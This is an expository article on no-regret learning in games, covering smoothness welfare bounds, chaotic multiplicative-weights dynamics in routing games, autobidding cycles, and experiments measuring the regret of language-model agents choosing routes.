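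If the equilibrium keeps moving, even extragradient can only follow it. Suppose the payoff is (x − a)(y − b), and the equilibrium (a, b) moves a distance d each round. With η = 0.1, extragradient trails an equilibrium moving in a straight line by about 10d. If the equilibrium moves around a circle at the same rate as play naturally rotates, about one lap every 62 rounds, its moves amplify play's own rotation. Play then ends up about 200d from the equilibrium, although the circle's radius is only about 10d. Larger steps reduce both distances, to about 2d and 10d with η = 0.5, but they also make players react more strongly to noise in the payoffs they observe.

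## What do averaged welfare bounds guarantee, and what harm do they allow?

Players whose strategies never settle can still have low regret, and in many games low regret is enough to limit their average total cost. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a planner could achieve by choosing everyone's actions.

The price of anarchy applies to players at an equilibrium, which learners may never reach. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, instead considered any sequence of play in which every player's regret vanishes. They called the corresponding ratio the price of total anarchy and proved that it equals the price of anarchy in several classes of games. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, identified a property he calls smoothness, which underlies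 many such results.

### From regret to social cost

Let Cᵢ(s) be player i's cost when the players' joint action is s, and let C(s) be the sum over all players. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two joint actions s and s*,

Σ over i of Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

Each term on the left is player i's cost when it plays its action in s* and the others stay at s. Smoothness therefore limits how much the others' current behaviour can raise a player's cost when it plays its part in a good outcome. If μ is below 1, a bound on average cost follows in a few steps.

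1. Let s* be the joint action with the lowest total cost, and s(t) the joint action in round t. Write δᵢ(t) for what player i would have saved in that round by playing sᵢ* instead.
2. The total cost in round t is what the lone switchers would have paid plus what they would have saved: C(s(t)) = Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ(t)) + Σ δᵢ(t).
3. By smoothness, C(s(t)) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s(t)) + Σ δᵢ(t).
4. Collecting the terms in C(s(t)) gives C(s(t)) ≤ [λ C(s*) + Σ δᵢ(t)] / (1 − μ).
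5. Now average over T rounds. Since sᵢ* is a single fixed action, player i's savings add up to at most its regret.

The result is

average cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + (total regret of all players) / ((1 − μ)T).

As regret vanishes, only the first term remains. The proof never uses the players' learning rules, and it works whether or not play converges.

The standard example is a congestion game in which the cost of each road rises linearly with the number of drivers on it. Suppose a road has z drivers now and would have y in the best outcome. If the cost per driver equals the number of drivers, the lone switchers pay at most y(z + 1) on this road, and for whole numbers

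y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Summing this over all roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and the same holds for any linear costs. The ratio λ/(1 − μ) is 5/2, so the long-run average total cost for no-regret drivers is at most 2.5 times the optimum.

Some networks reach this limit. Suppose three drivers each have their own main road and side road, and each road takes as many minutes to cross as it has users. If all drivers use their own two roads, each trip takes 2 minutes. Each driver can instead take the other two main roads and the next driver's side road, with the first driver following the third. If all do so, every main road has two users and every side road has one, so each trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. A driver who switched back alone would still take 3 + 2 = 5 minutes, so this is an equilibrium with 2.5 times the optimal travel time.

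When players maximise payoffs, a similar argument gives a lower bound on welfare. Roughgarden shows that no-regret players in certain auctions and facility-location games obtain at least half the best possible welfare in the long run. But some games have no useful smoothness bound. In many network-formation games, for example, a player who switches to its part of the best network can leave the network disconnected, which makes the cost infinite.

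### How bad can individual rounds be?

An average of 2.5 leaves room for much worse rounds. Suppose that ordinary rounds cost 1, the optimum, and bad rounds cost 100. If f is the share of bad rounds, the average is 1 + 99f, which reaches 2.5 at f = 1.5/99, or about 1.5%. The bound therefore allows 151 bad rounds in 10,000. Other levels of severity give:

| Cost of a bad round (optimum = 1) | Bad rounds allowed in 10,000 |
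|---|---|
| 5 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 1,666 |
| 100 | 151 |
| 1,000 | 15 |

The average doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, so the bad ones can come all in a row. After 9,849 ordinary rounds, 151 consecutive bad ones still leave the average just below 2.5. The bad stretch can be longer if more ordinary rounds come before it, up to 15,151 rounds in a million.

No-regret play can come close to this. Suppose 100 drivers choose among 100 identical roads, and each driver's travel time again equals the number of drivers on their road. For 9,900 days, each driver has a road to themselves and moves to the next road each day. For the next 100 days, all 100 drivers take the same road, a different one each day.

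Each driver's cost is 9,900 for the ordinary days and 100 × 100 for the pile-ups, or 19,900 in total. A driver who had always taken the same road would have been alone on it for 99 of the ordinary days and shared it on the other 9,801, for a cost of 19,701. During the pile-ups, the driver's cost would have been 100 on one day and 1 on each of the other 99, or 199. The total would again have been 19,900. No driver has any regret, although the cost on each of the last 100 days was 100 times the optimum.

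This schedule is also a correlated equilibrium, which is a stricter condition than coarse correlated equilibrium. If a driver had replaced every trip on one road with a trip on another, the driver's cost would not have changed.

### What learners have been shown to do

Ordinary learning rules would not produce such a schedule. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues) points out that contrived no-regret algorithms can steer play to any correlated equilibrium, including the worst one. It contrasts this with earlier work on MWU and its continuous-time limit in congestion games, which found that if road costs are random, play in almost all such games converges to a pure Nash equilibrium.

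In some games, low regret alone limits the number of bad days. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) studied routing with so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic. They showed that low regret brings average travel time close to that of the fastest available routes. Good days cannot offset bad ones, because the total time drivers would save by switching to equilibrium routes is at least zero every day. If average regret per driver is 0.01, the average saving can exceed 0.1 on at most 10% of days.

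This protection depends on low regret. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) describes a route-choice model in which regret stays high under MWU with a fixed step size. Average costs in this model can approach twice the optimum, even though the price of anarchy is 1.

Two no-regret rules can earn different average rewards in the same environment, as Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026) note in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?*. They prove that a version of the replicator dynamics that anticipates payoffs does at least as well as the standard version against every payoff sequence. Predicting how often bad rounds occur therefore requires studying the specific rule and game.

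### When the average misstates the harm

In an average, good rounds offset bad ones. That makes little sense if the damage is permanent or starts at a threshold. A bridge that collapses under 100 trucks doesn't recover when traffic is light for the next 99 days. The same problem arises in training when over-compliance in some rounds cancels out safety violations in others.

Blum and colleagues found that the welfare guarantee can weaken when social cost is measured at the worst point in the system rather than as a sum. They considered n identical links and measured social cost by the load on the busiest link. The ratio of this cost to the optimum is at most of order log n/log log n at a Nash equilibrium, but it can be of order √n or more with no-regret players.

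For example, in the game with 100 roads, suppose that every day ten drivers share one road while the other 90 drive alone, with roads and drivers rotating evenly. The average cost is (10 × 10 + 90)/100 = 1.9. Any fixed road would have cost a driver 1.99 on average, because each of the other 99 drivers uses it on one day in 100. So no driver has any regret, even though one road carries ten times its optimal load every day.

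Total welfare also doesn't show who bears the loss. In a zero-sum game, it stays the same however much one player loses. Each player's own regret guarantee still offers some protection. For example, in a game by Blum and colleagues, k souvenir sellers choose where to stand and n tourists buy from the first stall they reach. A no-regret seller gets at least n/(2k − 2) sales a day on average in the long run, whatever the others do. With ten sellers and 900 tourists, the guaranteed minimum is 50 sales, compared with an equal share of 90.

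Bystanders have no such guarantee because they are not players. When two firms compete on price, each charges only what the product costs to make in the standard equilibrium. *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* (Ligett and Piliouras) reports that firms that minimise regret can earn significant profits. If welfare counts only the firms, the higher prices look like an improvement, even though buyers pay more.

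Cycling can hurt a bystander even if it leaves every average unchanged. In an invented example, two delivery firms choose each day whether to load their trucks on the north or the south side of a street. As in matching pennies, the first firm wants to be on the same side as the second, while the second wants to be on the opposite side from the first. If both load on the north side, their trucks block the entrance to a clinic.

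At equilibrium, each firm chooses a side at random, and the trucks block the entrance on a quarter of days. If the firms instead follow the closed orbit of idealised MWU through probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, each cycle takes about 80 days with η = 0.1. The trucks still block the entrance on a quarter of days on average, but for about 20 days in each cycle the daily chance is between 45% and 67%. If the clinic runs out of medicine after five blocked days in a row, the chance that a given five-day stretch causes this is 0.1% at equilibrium and about 13% at the peak of the cycle.

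### A slow start

The figure of 151 bad rounds also holds only if regret has already vanished. For 100 drivers on 100 roads, with costs between 1 and 100, Freund and Schapire's bound allows each driver an average regret of about 3.05 after 10,000 rounds. Divided by 1 − μ = 2/3, this regret adds 4.6 to the welfare bound, raising it from 2.5 to 7.1 times the optimum. The bound would then allow 613 bad rounds instead of 151. The added term falls below 1 only after about 204,000 rounds, or 560 years at one round per day.

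In *Learning in Games*, Foster, Li and colleagues get a better bound by measuring each learner's regret against a benchmark slightly easier than the best fixed action. With this benchmark, they show that many learning rules, including plain MWU, quickly lead to approximately optimal outcomes.

The MWU proof shows why. With η = 0.1, 100 actions and losses between 0 and 1, it bounds a learner's total loss by 48.4 plus 1.051 times the total loss of the best action. The 48.4 does not grow with time. With this bound, the smoothness argument limits the 100 drivers' average cost to (2.70 + 7,448/T) times the optimum. As T grows, this factor approaches 2.70, which is slightly worse than 2.5, but after 10,000 rounds it is 3.4 instead of 7.1.

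### Cycles that beat every equilibrium

Settling at an equilibrium is sometimes worse for learners than not settling. In 2011, Kleinberg, Ligett, Piliouras and Tardos analysed a game in which three players stand in a ring and each chooses heads or tails. A player earns nothing if its choice matches the previous player's. Otherwise it earns 1 for heads and M for tails.

When M = 9, each player at the only Nash equilibrium shows heads with probability 1/10 and earns 0.9, for a total of 2.7. If two players match and the third differs, the three payoffs are 0, 1 and 9 in some order, which gives the maximum total of 10.

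Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for large enough M (at least 7 in part of the proof), the replicator dynamics approach a cycle through the six outcomes of this kind, unless the players start with identical probabilities. The player who earns nothing switches, which makes the next player in the ring match and earn nothing, and so on. Total welfare approaches 10, almost four times the equilibrium value.

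In the long run, no player does worse on average than at equilibrium. If the previous player shows heads a fraction a of the time, always playing heads earns 1 − a on average and always playing tails earns 9a. Whatever a is, the larger of these is at least 0.9, so a player with vanishing regret must average at least 0.9 in the long run.

However, the periods in which each player earns nothing keep getting longer. As play approaches the pure outcomes, each player builds up a larger lead for its current action and needs longer to undo it. A simplified calculation that treats each switch as instant suggests that with M = 9, each stage of the cycle lasts about ten times as long as the one two stages earlier. The cycle is much better for the group, but a player that cannot survive a long period without income might still prefer the equilibrium.

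### Regret over every interval

A learner can avoid some long bad stretches by keeping its regret low over every interval of rounds, not just over the whole history. The smoothness inequality holds in each round, so it also holds on average over any interval. Low combined regret on an interval therefore limits the average cost there.

MWU does not guarantee this, because it can be very slow to return to an action that did badly. A learner that uses gradient steps returns faster. It moves its strategy x(t) by a step of size η against its losses ℓ(t), and then to the nearest valid probability distribution.

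1. For any fixed strategy u, the squared distance |x(t) − u|² changes in one round by at most −2η times the learner's extra loss compared with u, plus η²|ℓ(t)|².
2. Adding this up over an interval bounds the regret there by |x − u|²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ |ℓ(t)|², where x is the strategy at the start of the interval.
3. The squared distance between two mixed strategies is at most 2. The first term is therefore at most 1/η, whatever happened before the interval.

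This would break up the pile-ups on the 100 roads. If we rescale losses so that driving alone has loss 0 and a full pile-up has loss 1, each driver's losses on the 100 roads sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most 1. With η = 0.1, regret over any L consecutive rounds is then at most 10 + 0.05L. Drivers who went through L pile-ups in a row would each lose L, while a road unused during that stretch would have had loss 0. L can therefore be at most 10, however long the drivers have been playing. A bound on ordinary regret allows 10,000 pile-ups in a row after 990,000 good days.

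But the drivers could still have one pile-up after every 99 ordinary days. This pattern satisfies the new bound and produces 100 pile-ups in 10,000 days, the same number as before. Bounding interval regret spreads the bad rounds out without necessarily reducing their number. That helps a clinic that can cope with one blocked day but not with five, although it doesn't help when a single bad round does permanent damage.

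One drawback is that the fixed step size leaves the term 0.05L. Smaller steps reduce this term but allow longer bad stretches. Interval regret also measures only what the players could have saved, so it does not directly protect bystanders.

### When one player deviates

The smoothness bound requires every player to have low regret. Other learning rules, designed to maximize total payoff directly, can do so in a broad class of games even if each player sees only its own actions and payoffs, provided that everyone follows the same rule. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study what happens when one player does not follow the rule. Their results cover games in which every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside the group.

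They show that no such rule stays efficient in all these games if one player always repeats the same action. The proof uses a game with three players, each choosing A or B. If player 3 always plays B, player 1 earns 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever player 2 does. In one version of the game, player 2 can earn 0.9 if player 1 plays A, so A is efficient. In another version, that payoff is 0, so player 1 should play B. Player 1 sees the same payoffs in both versions, so no rule can make it choose correctly in both.

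A selfish player can do more damage. Shah and Marden use a prisoner's dilemma in which two players earn 0.5 each if both play A and 0.2 each if both play B. If one plays B against A, that player earns 0.8 and the other earns nothing. When both follow an efficient rule, they play A. Now one of them keeps using the rule but feeds it false values for its own payoffs:

| Deviant's action, other's action | True payoffs | Deviant's false payoff | Sum the rule maximises |
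|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| A, B | 0, 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B, A | 0.8, 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B, B | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Play now leads to B for the deviant and A for the other player. The deviant's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the other player's falls to zero. This works against every rule of this kind that maximises total payoff, so none of them can remove the incentive to deviate.

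No-regret learners avoid this exploitation but do not reach the efficient outcome. In this game, playing A always earns a player at least 0.2 less than playing B, so two no-regret players end up playing B and earn 0.2 each. A no-regret player also earns at least 0.2 on average in the long run, whatever the other player does.

In some games, low regret also protects total welfare when other players behave arbitrarily. Blum and colleagues prove this for a class that includes some facility-location games, provided that extra activity never lowers welfare. In these games, average welfare approaches at least half of what the no-regret players could have achieved on their own, however many arbitrary players are added. In other games, adding such players can make both total welfare and the no-regret players' own payoffs arbitrarily bad.

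## How costly can play be while its average looks perfect?

The averaged welfare bounds depend on players having low regret, which MWU with a fixed step size does not guarantee. Chotibut and colleagues show the consequence in a traffic model where many travellers choose between two routes every morning. The split between the routes, averaged over time, exactly matches the equilibrium, yet trips can take almost twice as long as necessary.

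### The model

Let N be the total demand and x the share of travellers on route one. A trip takes αNx on route one and βN(1 − x) on route two, in units that make α + β = 1. No single traveller noticeably affects traffic. All travellers see both travel times, use MWU with the same step size η, and start with the same probabilities, so x is also each traveller's probability of taking route one.

1. MWU multiplies the probability of route one by exp(−ηαNx) and that of route two by exp(−ηβN(1 − x)), then rescales.
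2. Only the difference between the travel times matters, and αNx − βN(1 − x) = N(x − β).
3. Write b for β and a for ηN. The next day's share on route one is

x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))).

The only equilibrium is x = b, where both routes take equally long. This split also has the lowest average travel time, so the price of anarchy is 1. Doubling demand doubles a, which has the same effect as making every traveller react twice as strongly.

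The map is easier to follow in terms of the log odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), which fall by a(x − b) each day.

### Why travellers overshoot

Suppose each route takes 30 minutes when traffic splits evenly and 60 minutes when everyone uses it, so b = 0.5. With a = 20, a morning with 51% on route one leads to the following shares on later days:

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on route one | 51% | 46% | 65% | 8% | 99.7% | 1.8% |

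Travellers are right to leave the slower route, but they all switch at once, and the other route becomes even more crowded.

Near equilibrium, the share's distance from b changes by a factor of 1 − ab(1 − b) each day, which is 1 − a/4 when b = 0.5. In that case, the share approaches equilibrium from one side if a is below 4. If a is between 4 and 8, it overshoots, but by less each day. Above 8, the swings grow. For other values of b, the swings grow when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is about 9.5 for b = 0.7. In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, however, MWU drifts away from equilibrium at any fixed step size.

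In the example, the two routes' travel times when full add up to 120 minutes, so a = 120η and the limit of 8 corresponds to η = 1/15 per minute. At that step size, travellers roughly halve the odds of taking a route that was ten minutes slower.

### The two-day cycle

In the symmetric case, the swings grow until they settle into a cycle in which the share alternates between x and 1 − x. The log odds must then change sign every day, which requires

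2 ln(x/(1 − x)) = a(x − 0.5).

With a = 20 the solution is x = 0.9928, which makes both sides about 9.86. So 99.3% of travellers crowd onto one route and nearly all of them switch to the other the next day. Their trips take 59.6 minutes, while the remaining 0.7% need less than half a minute. The average trip takes 59.1 minutes instead of 30, or 1.97 times the optimum. Other values of a give:

| a | Share on the crowded route | Average share on route one | Average cost (optimum = 1) |
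|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 78% | 50% | 1.30 |
| 10 | 86% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 12 | 93% | 50% | 1.74 |
| 20 | 99.3% | 50% | 1.97 |

If demand exceeds the limit by only an eighth, the average trip takes 30% longer than it should. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for b = 0.5 and any a above 8, all but countably many starting points lead to the two-day cycle, and that the cycle's average travel time approaches the worst possible value as a grows.

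### Cost depends on the variance

The average share equals b for every value of a and every b, whether play settles, cycles or becomes chaotic.

1. Over T days, the log odds fall by a times the sum of (x − b).
2. They fall whenever x is above b and rise whenever it is below, by less than a per day, so they stay within fixed limits.
3. The sum of (x − b) therefore stays bounded too. Dividing it by T shows that the average of x approaches b.

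Average cost depends on how far x strays from b. With α = 1 − b and β = b, the average travel time on a given day is

N[(1 − b)x² + b(1 − x)²] = N[b(1 − b) + (x − b)²].

The optimal cost is Nb(1 − b), so the ratio of actual to optimal cost is 1 + (x − b)²/(b(1 − b)). The ratio's average excess over 1 across many days is the variance of x divided by b(1 − b). In the example, the variance is 0.4928², or 0.243, and b(1 − b) is 0.25, so the excess is 0.97.

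A quantity between 0 and 1 with average b has variance at most b(1 − b). With two routes and linear costs, the long-run average cost therefore cannot exceed twice the optimum. A single day can cost more than that when the routes differ. With b = 0.7, a day on which everyone took route two would cost 3.3 times the optimum.

### Why the welfare theorem still holds

The smoothness argument bounds average cost by a multiple of the optimum plus a term for regret, and regret does not vanish here. In the two-day cycle, a traveller who always took route one would spend 59.6 minutes on half the days and 0.4 minutes on the others, an average of 30. The MWU travellers average 59.1 minutes, so each has a regret of about 29 minutes a day, however long the cycle continues. Because no single traveller affects traffic, anyone who stuck to one route would save that time.

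For any b, the long-run average regret is N times the variance of x. This equals the excess cost over the optimum, so if regret vanished in this model, the excess cost would too.

The usual bound for MWU does not help with such a large step. If we rescale travel times so that a full route takes 1, a = 20 corresponds to a step size of 10. The bound then allows a traveller's total travel time to be about ten times what it would have been on the better route. A traveller who followed Freund and Schapire's formula for 1,000 days would use a step size of about 0.04, while the swings begin at step sizes above 4.

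The model's relevance therefore depends on whether real learners take such large steps. They may, because demand can grow without people reacting less to a ten-minute delay. Someone who scaled the step size to the worst possible jam would have to react less to each minute of delay as the city grew. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) cite experimental and econometric studies in which people's learning rates can be much larger than the standard regret bounds require. These studies support large steps in general but do not show that commuters exceed this model's limit.

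### Chaos when the routes differ

If b is not 0.5, play becomes more complicated as a grows. In simulations by Chotibut and colleagues with b = 0.7, play settles when a is small. At larger values of a, it follows a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, and eventually becomes irregular. They prove that for every b other than 0.5, a three-day cycle exists once a is large enough. For a continuous map of an interval to itself, a three-day cycle implies cycles of every length and Li–Yorke chaos. Li–Yorke chaos means that, for some uncountable set of starting points, the paths from any two points in the set come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often.

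With b = 0.7 and a = 20, one three-day cycle is easy to check:

| Day | Share on route one | Cost (optimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 2.55 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 1.43 |
| 3 | 97.1% | 1.35 |
| Average | 70.0% | 1.78 |

This cycle attracts nearby play, since small deviations from it almost halve every three days. Many starting points therefore lead to regular behaviour, even though the map is chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense. The theorem shows that irregular paths exist but not that they are typical. The simulations are better evidence of typical behaviour, since they show irregular play from an ordinary starting point at some values of a.

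Two cycles can also attract play at the same value of a. They have the same average share but can have different variances, so the average cost can depend on where play started.

Bielawski and colleagues (2021) show that chaos and convergence of the average also occur in FTRL with many other penalties, as long as the penalty's slope becomes infinite at the boundary. With one such penalty and b = 0.61, they find an equilibrium that attracts nearby play, while other starting points lead to chaos. Nudging play slightly away from that equilibrium and watching it return would not reveal the chaos.

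### Do shrinking steps solve the problem?

Average regret vanishes if the step size shrinks like 1/√t, but Chotibut and colleagues object that this can take too long to be useful, because the regret bound is proportional to the worst possible travel time M. With two routes, average regret after T days is at most about M√(ln 2/T). If the worst jam in a large city would last 100 hours, the bound falls to one hour per trip after 19 years and to six minutes after 1,900 years. Rescaling travel times so that M = 1 makes the bound look better, but a regret of 0.01 still means an hour per trip.

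This is an upper bound, and the model can settle much sooner. If a starts at a₁ and falls like a₁/√t, it reaches the symmetric limit of 8 after (a₁/8)² days, which is about six days for a₁ = 20, 625 days for a₁ = 200 and 171 years for a₁ = 2,000. So the costly period is long only if demand or reactions start far above the limit.

Demand can also grow while the step size shrinks. If demand grows at least as fast as √t, a never falls below the limit, and play can stay chaotic forever. Growth at the rate of √t is slower than linear, but it still requires demand to increase tenfold between day 100 and day 10,000.

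Chotibut and colleagues cite evidence from a more realistic setting, in which Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan simulated mobile devices choosing among wireless networks. With only 20 devices and three networks, MWU and a version for bandit feedback failed to reach equilibrium and did worse than simple greedy rules.

### More routes, steeper costs and finite populations

With three or more routes and linear costs, chaos always appears at high enough demand, even if all the routes are identical. For example, if there are three identical routes and travellers always split evenly between the second and third, those two act as a single larger route with an equilibrium share of 2/3, so the game reduces to the asymmetric two-route case. The proof covers only starting points with this kind of balance. But the average share on each route approaches equilibrium from any starting point that gives every route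 some traffic.

Losses are larger when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If travel time grows with the *p*-th power of traffic, *a* grows with the *p*-th power of demand, so for *p* = 4 doubling demand multiplies *a* by 16. When nearly everyone crowds onto one of two identical routes, total travel time is then almost 2⁴ = 16 times the optimum, while the average split is still 50/50 and the price of anarchy is still 1. If the two routes differ, the average share need not match the equilibrium, but the routes' average travel times still become equal, so the averages alone give no reason to prefer either route.

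The results also hold for a finite number of travellers who each see the expected travel times, provided they all start with exactly the same probabilities. Chotibut and colleagues acknowledge that this is a special starting point.

It matters most in the smallest case, which *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) had analysed earlier. Two players choose between two identical routes, and each route's cost is half the number of players on it. If η = 10 and both players start with the same probabilities, they follow the map above with a = 10 and b = 0.5. Each player ends up taking a given route with probability 86% one day and 14% the next, in step with the other player.

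With two players, a tiny difference between them breaks this cycle. If one starts at 85.6% and the other at 85.4%, the gap between their log odds more than doubles each round. After seven rounds, one player takes route one 76% of the time and the other 2%, and they soon settle on separate routes, which is the best outcome. In a large population, the cycle can last a long time. With 1,000 travellers, a = 20 and b = 0.5, each traveller affects the others so little that such a gap takes about 13 years to double.

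### Small changes to the learning rule

The exact form of the update also matters. Palaiopanos and colleagues compare MWU with a linear version that researchers often treat as interchangeable with it. The linear version multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost instead of by an exponential, and it converges in every congestion game for any ε that keeps these factors positive. In the two-player game with ε just below 1, players who start with equal probabilities move almost exactly to 50% in a single step. But keeping the factors positive requires ε below 1 divided by the highest possible cost, so the step size must shrink as demand grows.

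*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) similarly compares MWU with a model of imitation and a model of biological selection. All three approach the replicator dynamics as steps become small, but with larger steps they can behave very differently in simple congestion games.

Discounting old experience can help too. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) finds that it can prevent chaos. Play may still not settle, however. If travellers shrink their old log odds by 10% each day before adding the usual update, then with b = 0.5 the equilibrium is stable only for a below 7.6, slightly lower than the limit without discounting.

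Travellers could also adjust their step size to what they observe. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) models travellers who compare the average performance of the two routes so far. They take small steps if one route looks clearly better and large steps if the routes look alike. Chaos persists because the log odds are bounded, which makes the two routes' averages become equal even during wild swings. Travellers then conclude that the choice matters little and raise their step size towards its maximum. They would have noticed the problem if they had tracked the variance or their own regret.

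### What if travellers do not all react together?

The overshoot happens only if many travellers respond to the same news at once. In congestion games, play converges if players switch to better actions one at a time, but Palaiopanos and colleagues note that convergence is no longer guaranteed when two or more switch together.

The overshoot can happen even when travellers differ. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) allows any mix of initial beliefs and step sizes. If every traveller's value of a is below 8 by a clear margin, play converges to an equilibrium. If the routes differ and all travellers react strongly enough, play becomes chaotic. In one example with 999 types of traveller, whose values of a range from 6 to 42, the cost of each route keeps swinging irregularly. The average share of total traffic on each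 route still approaches its equilibrium value, although individual types can have different averages.

In that model, every traveller still updates every day. If instead a random tenth of travellers updated each day, using only that day's travel times, while the rest kept their old probabilities, the distance from b would be multiplied each day by 1 − 0.1ab(1 − b) near equilibrium. This would raise the stability limit on a tenfold, to 80 for b = 0.5. At a = 20, the distance from equilibrium would halve every day, whereas travellers who all update daily swap routes almost completely.

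## Do these results describe AI agents that interact today?

The learners in the theorems follow explicit update rules and mostly play the same game every round. Among deployed systems, the programs that bid for online ad space come closest to this. Language-model agents have no explicit update rule, so researchers have to measure their regret in experiments.

### Bidding cycles in search advertising

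Field evidence of cycling goes back more than twenty years. *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) studied bids from 2002 and 2003 on Overture, a company that sold advertising next to search results. Advertisers paid the amount they bid each time someone clicked their ad. Bids climbed in small steps, dropped sharply and climbed again, in a sawtooth pattern.

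An invented example shows why. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks a day and the second brings 50, and the lowest allowed bid is 10 cents. A click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to the other. The first advertiser can always take the second position for 10 cents a click and make a profit of $25 a day, so it prefers the top position only while that costs less than 35 cents a click. The two outbid each other a cent at a time until the price reaches 35 cents. The first advertiser then lowers its bid to 10 cents, the second lowers its bid to 11, and they start outbidding each other again.

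In each round, these bidders choose a best reply to the previous round's bids, as in fictitious play with a memory of one round. Cycles in bidding data therefore do not show that the bidders are no-regret learners.

### Automated bidders

Search engines later adopted auctions in which the winner pays a price set by the next-highest bid, and many advertisers now leave the bidding to software called an autobidder. An advertiser gives its autobidder a target, such as at least $3 of value for every dollar spent. The simplest autobidders bid the same multiple of their estimated value for every item. They raise this multiplier when returns are above the target and lower it when returns are below. Each autobidder's multiplier affects the prices that others pay, so they all keep adjusting to each other.

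*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) shows that autobidding programs can cycle, or follow orbits that never exactly repeat but remain regular. They can also have two stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one they reach. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) finds that play can also be chaotic. In discrete rounds with large steps, two autobidders and two items are enough for Li–Yorke chaos.

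Their continuous-time result doesn't depend on step size. They construct a market that imitates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. The difficulty is that competition provides only one kind of influence: a higher multiplier raises rivals' prices and so pushes their multipliers down. The circuit also needs variables that push each other up. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore add an autobidder whose multiplier n responds to another multiplier m according to

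dn/dt = λ(3 − m − n).

If λ is large, n stays close to 3 − m, so it falls whenever m rises. A third autobidder that competes with the added one then faces lower prices when m rises, so its multiplier goes up.

According to the theorem, a market can imitate the circuit to any desired accuracy. The evidence that the resulting market is chaotic is partly numerical, and includes a simulation in which nearby paths separate exponentially. Neither the theorem nor the simulation uses data from real advertising markets, so they establish that chaos is possible but not that it is common.

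Other theorems give conditions under which bidding does settle. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) describes a 2019 result by Balseiro and Gur about second-price auctions in which bidders have budgets. The bids converge to a unique equilibrium if expected spending satisfies a strong form of the monotonicity condition.

Welfare can also be acceptable when bids never settle. Anagnostides and colleagues cite two papers on closely related bidding rules that prove, without assuming convergence, that liquid welfare is at least half the optimum. Liquid welfare counts an advertiser's value only up to what it is willing to pay. Like the smoothness bounds, this guarantee applies to the market as a whole.

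### Language models that choose a route

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on repeated decisions and games in which the models learned what every option would have earned. In a large share of the decision problems, and also in the repeated games, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for a no-regret learner. However, a finite test cannot establish a no-regret guarantee, because the guarantee must hold against every opponent and in the long run.

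In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) ran an experiment that resembles the two-route traffic model. In each of 40 rounds, 18 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between two routes. Each agent lost 210 points plus 10 for every agent on its route, so everyone lost 300 when the agents split evenly.

The experiment varied the record of past rounds that agents received. They saw either the full transcript or a summary, either their payoffs or their regrets, and either everyone's choices or only their own. Two of the eight formats are shown here, together with MWU and with people who played the same game in a 2009 laboratory study:

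| Players | Average number on each route |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full transcript, payoffs and everyone's choices | 9.03 and 8.97 |
| GPT-4o, summary, regrets and own choices only | 7.86 and 10.14 |
| MWU | 9.01 and 8.99 |
| People | 9.02 and 8.98 |

By this measure, the agents with full transcripts look almost perfect and those with summaries look worst, but in individual rounds the order was reversed. With full transcripts, only about 15% of agents were on the emptier route in a typical round, a split of about 15 to 3. With summaries, about 40% were, close to the 41% expected if all 18 agents had flipped coins. Coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 in fewer than 1% of rounds, so the agents with full transcripts were crowding together far more than chance would explain.

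When the agents split 15 to 3 between the routes, the average trip costs 340 points. An agent on the crowded route pays 360, which is 110 more than the 250 it would have paid on the other. Goodyear and colleagues measure regret this way, against the best route in each round, and find that it is four to five times lower with summaries. Ordinary regret can also be high here. If the crowd swapped routes every round, an agent that moved with it would pay 55 points a round more than if it had always taken the same route.

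Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and suspect that agents with full transcripts often considered only the previous round. They call this evidence anecdotal, but that habit would explain why so many agents overreacted together.

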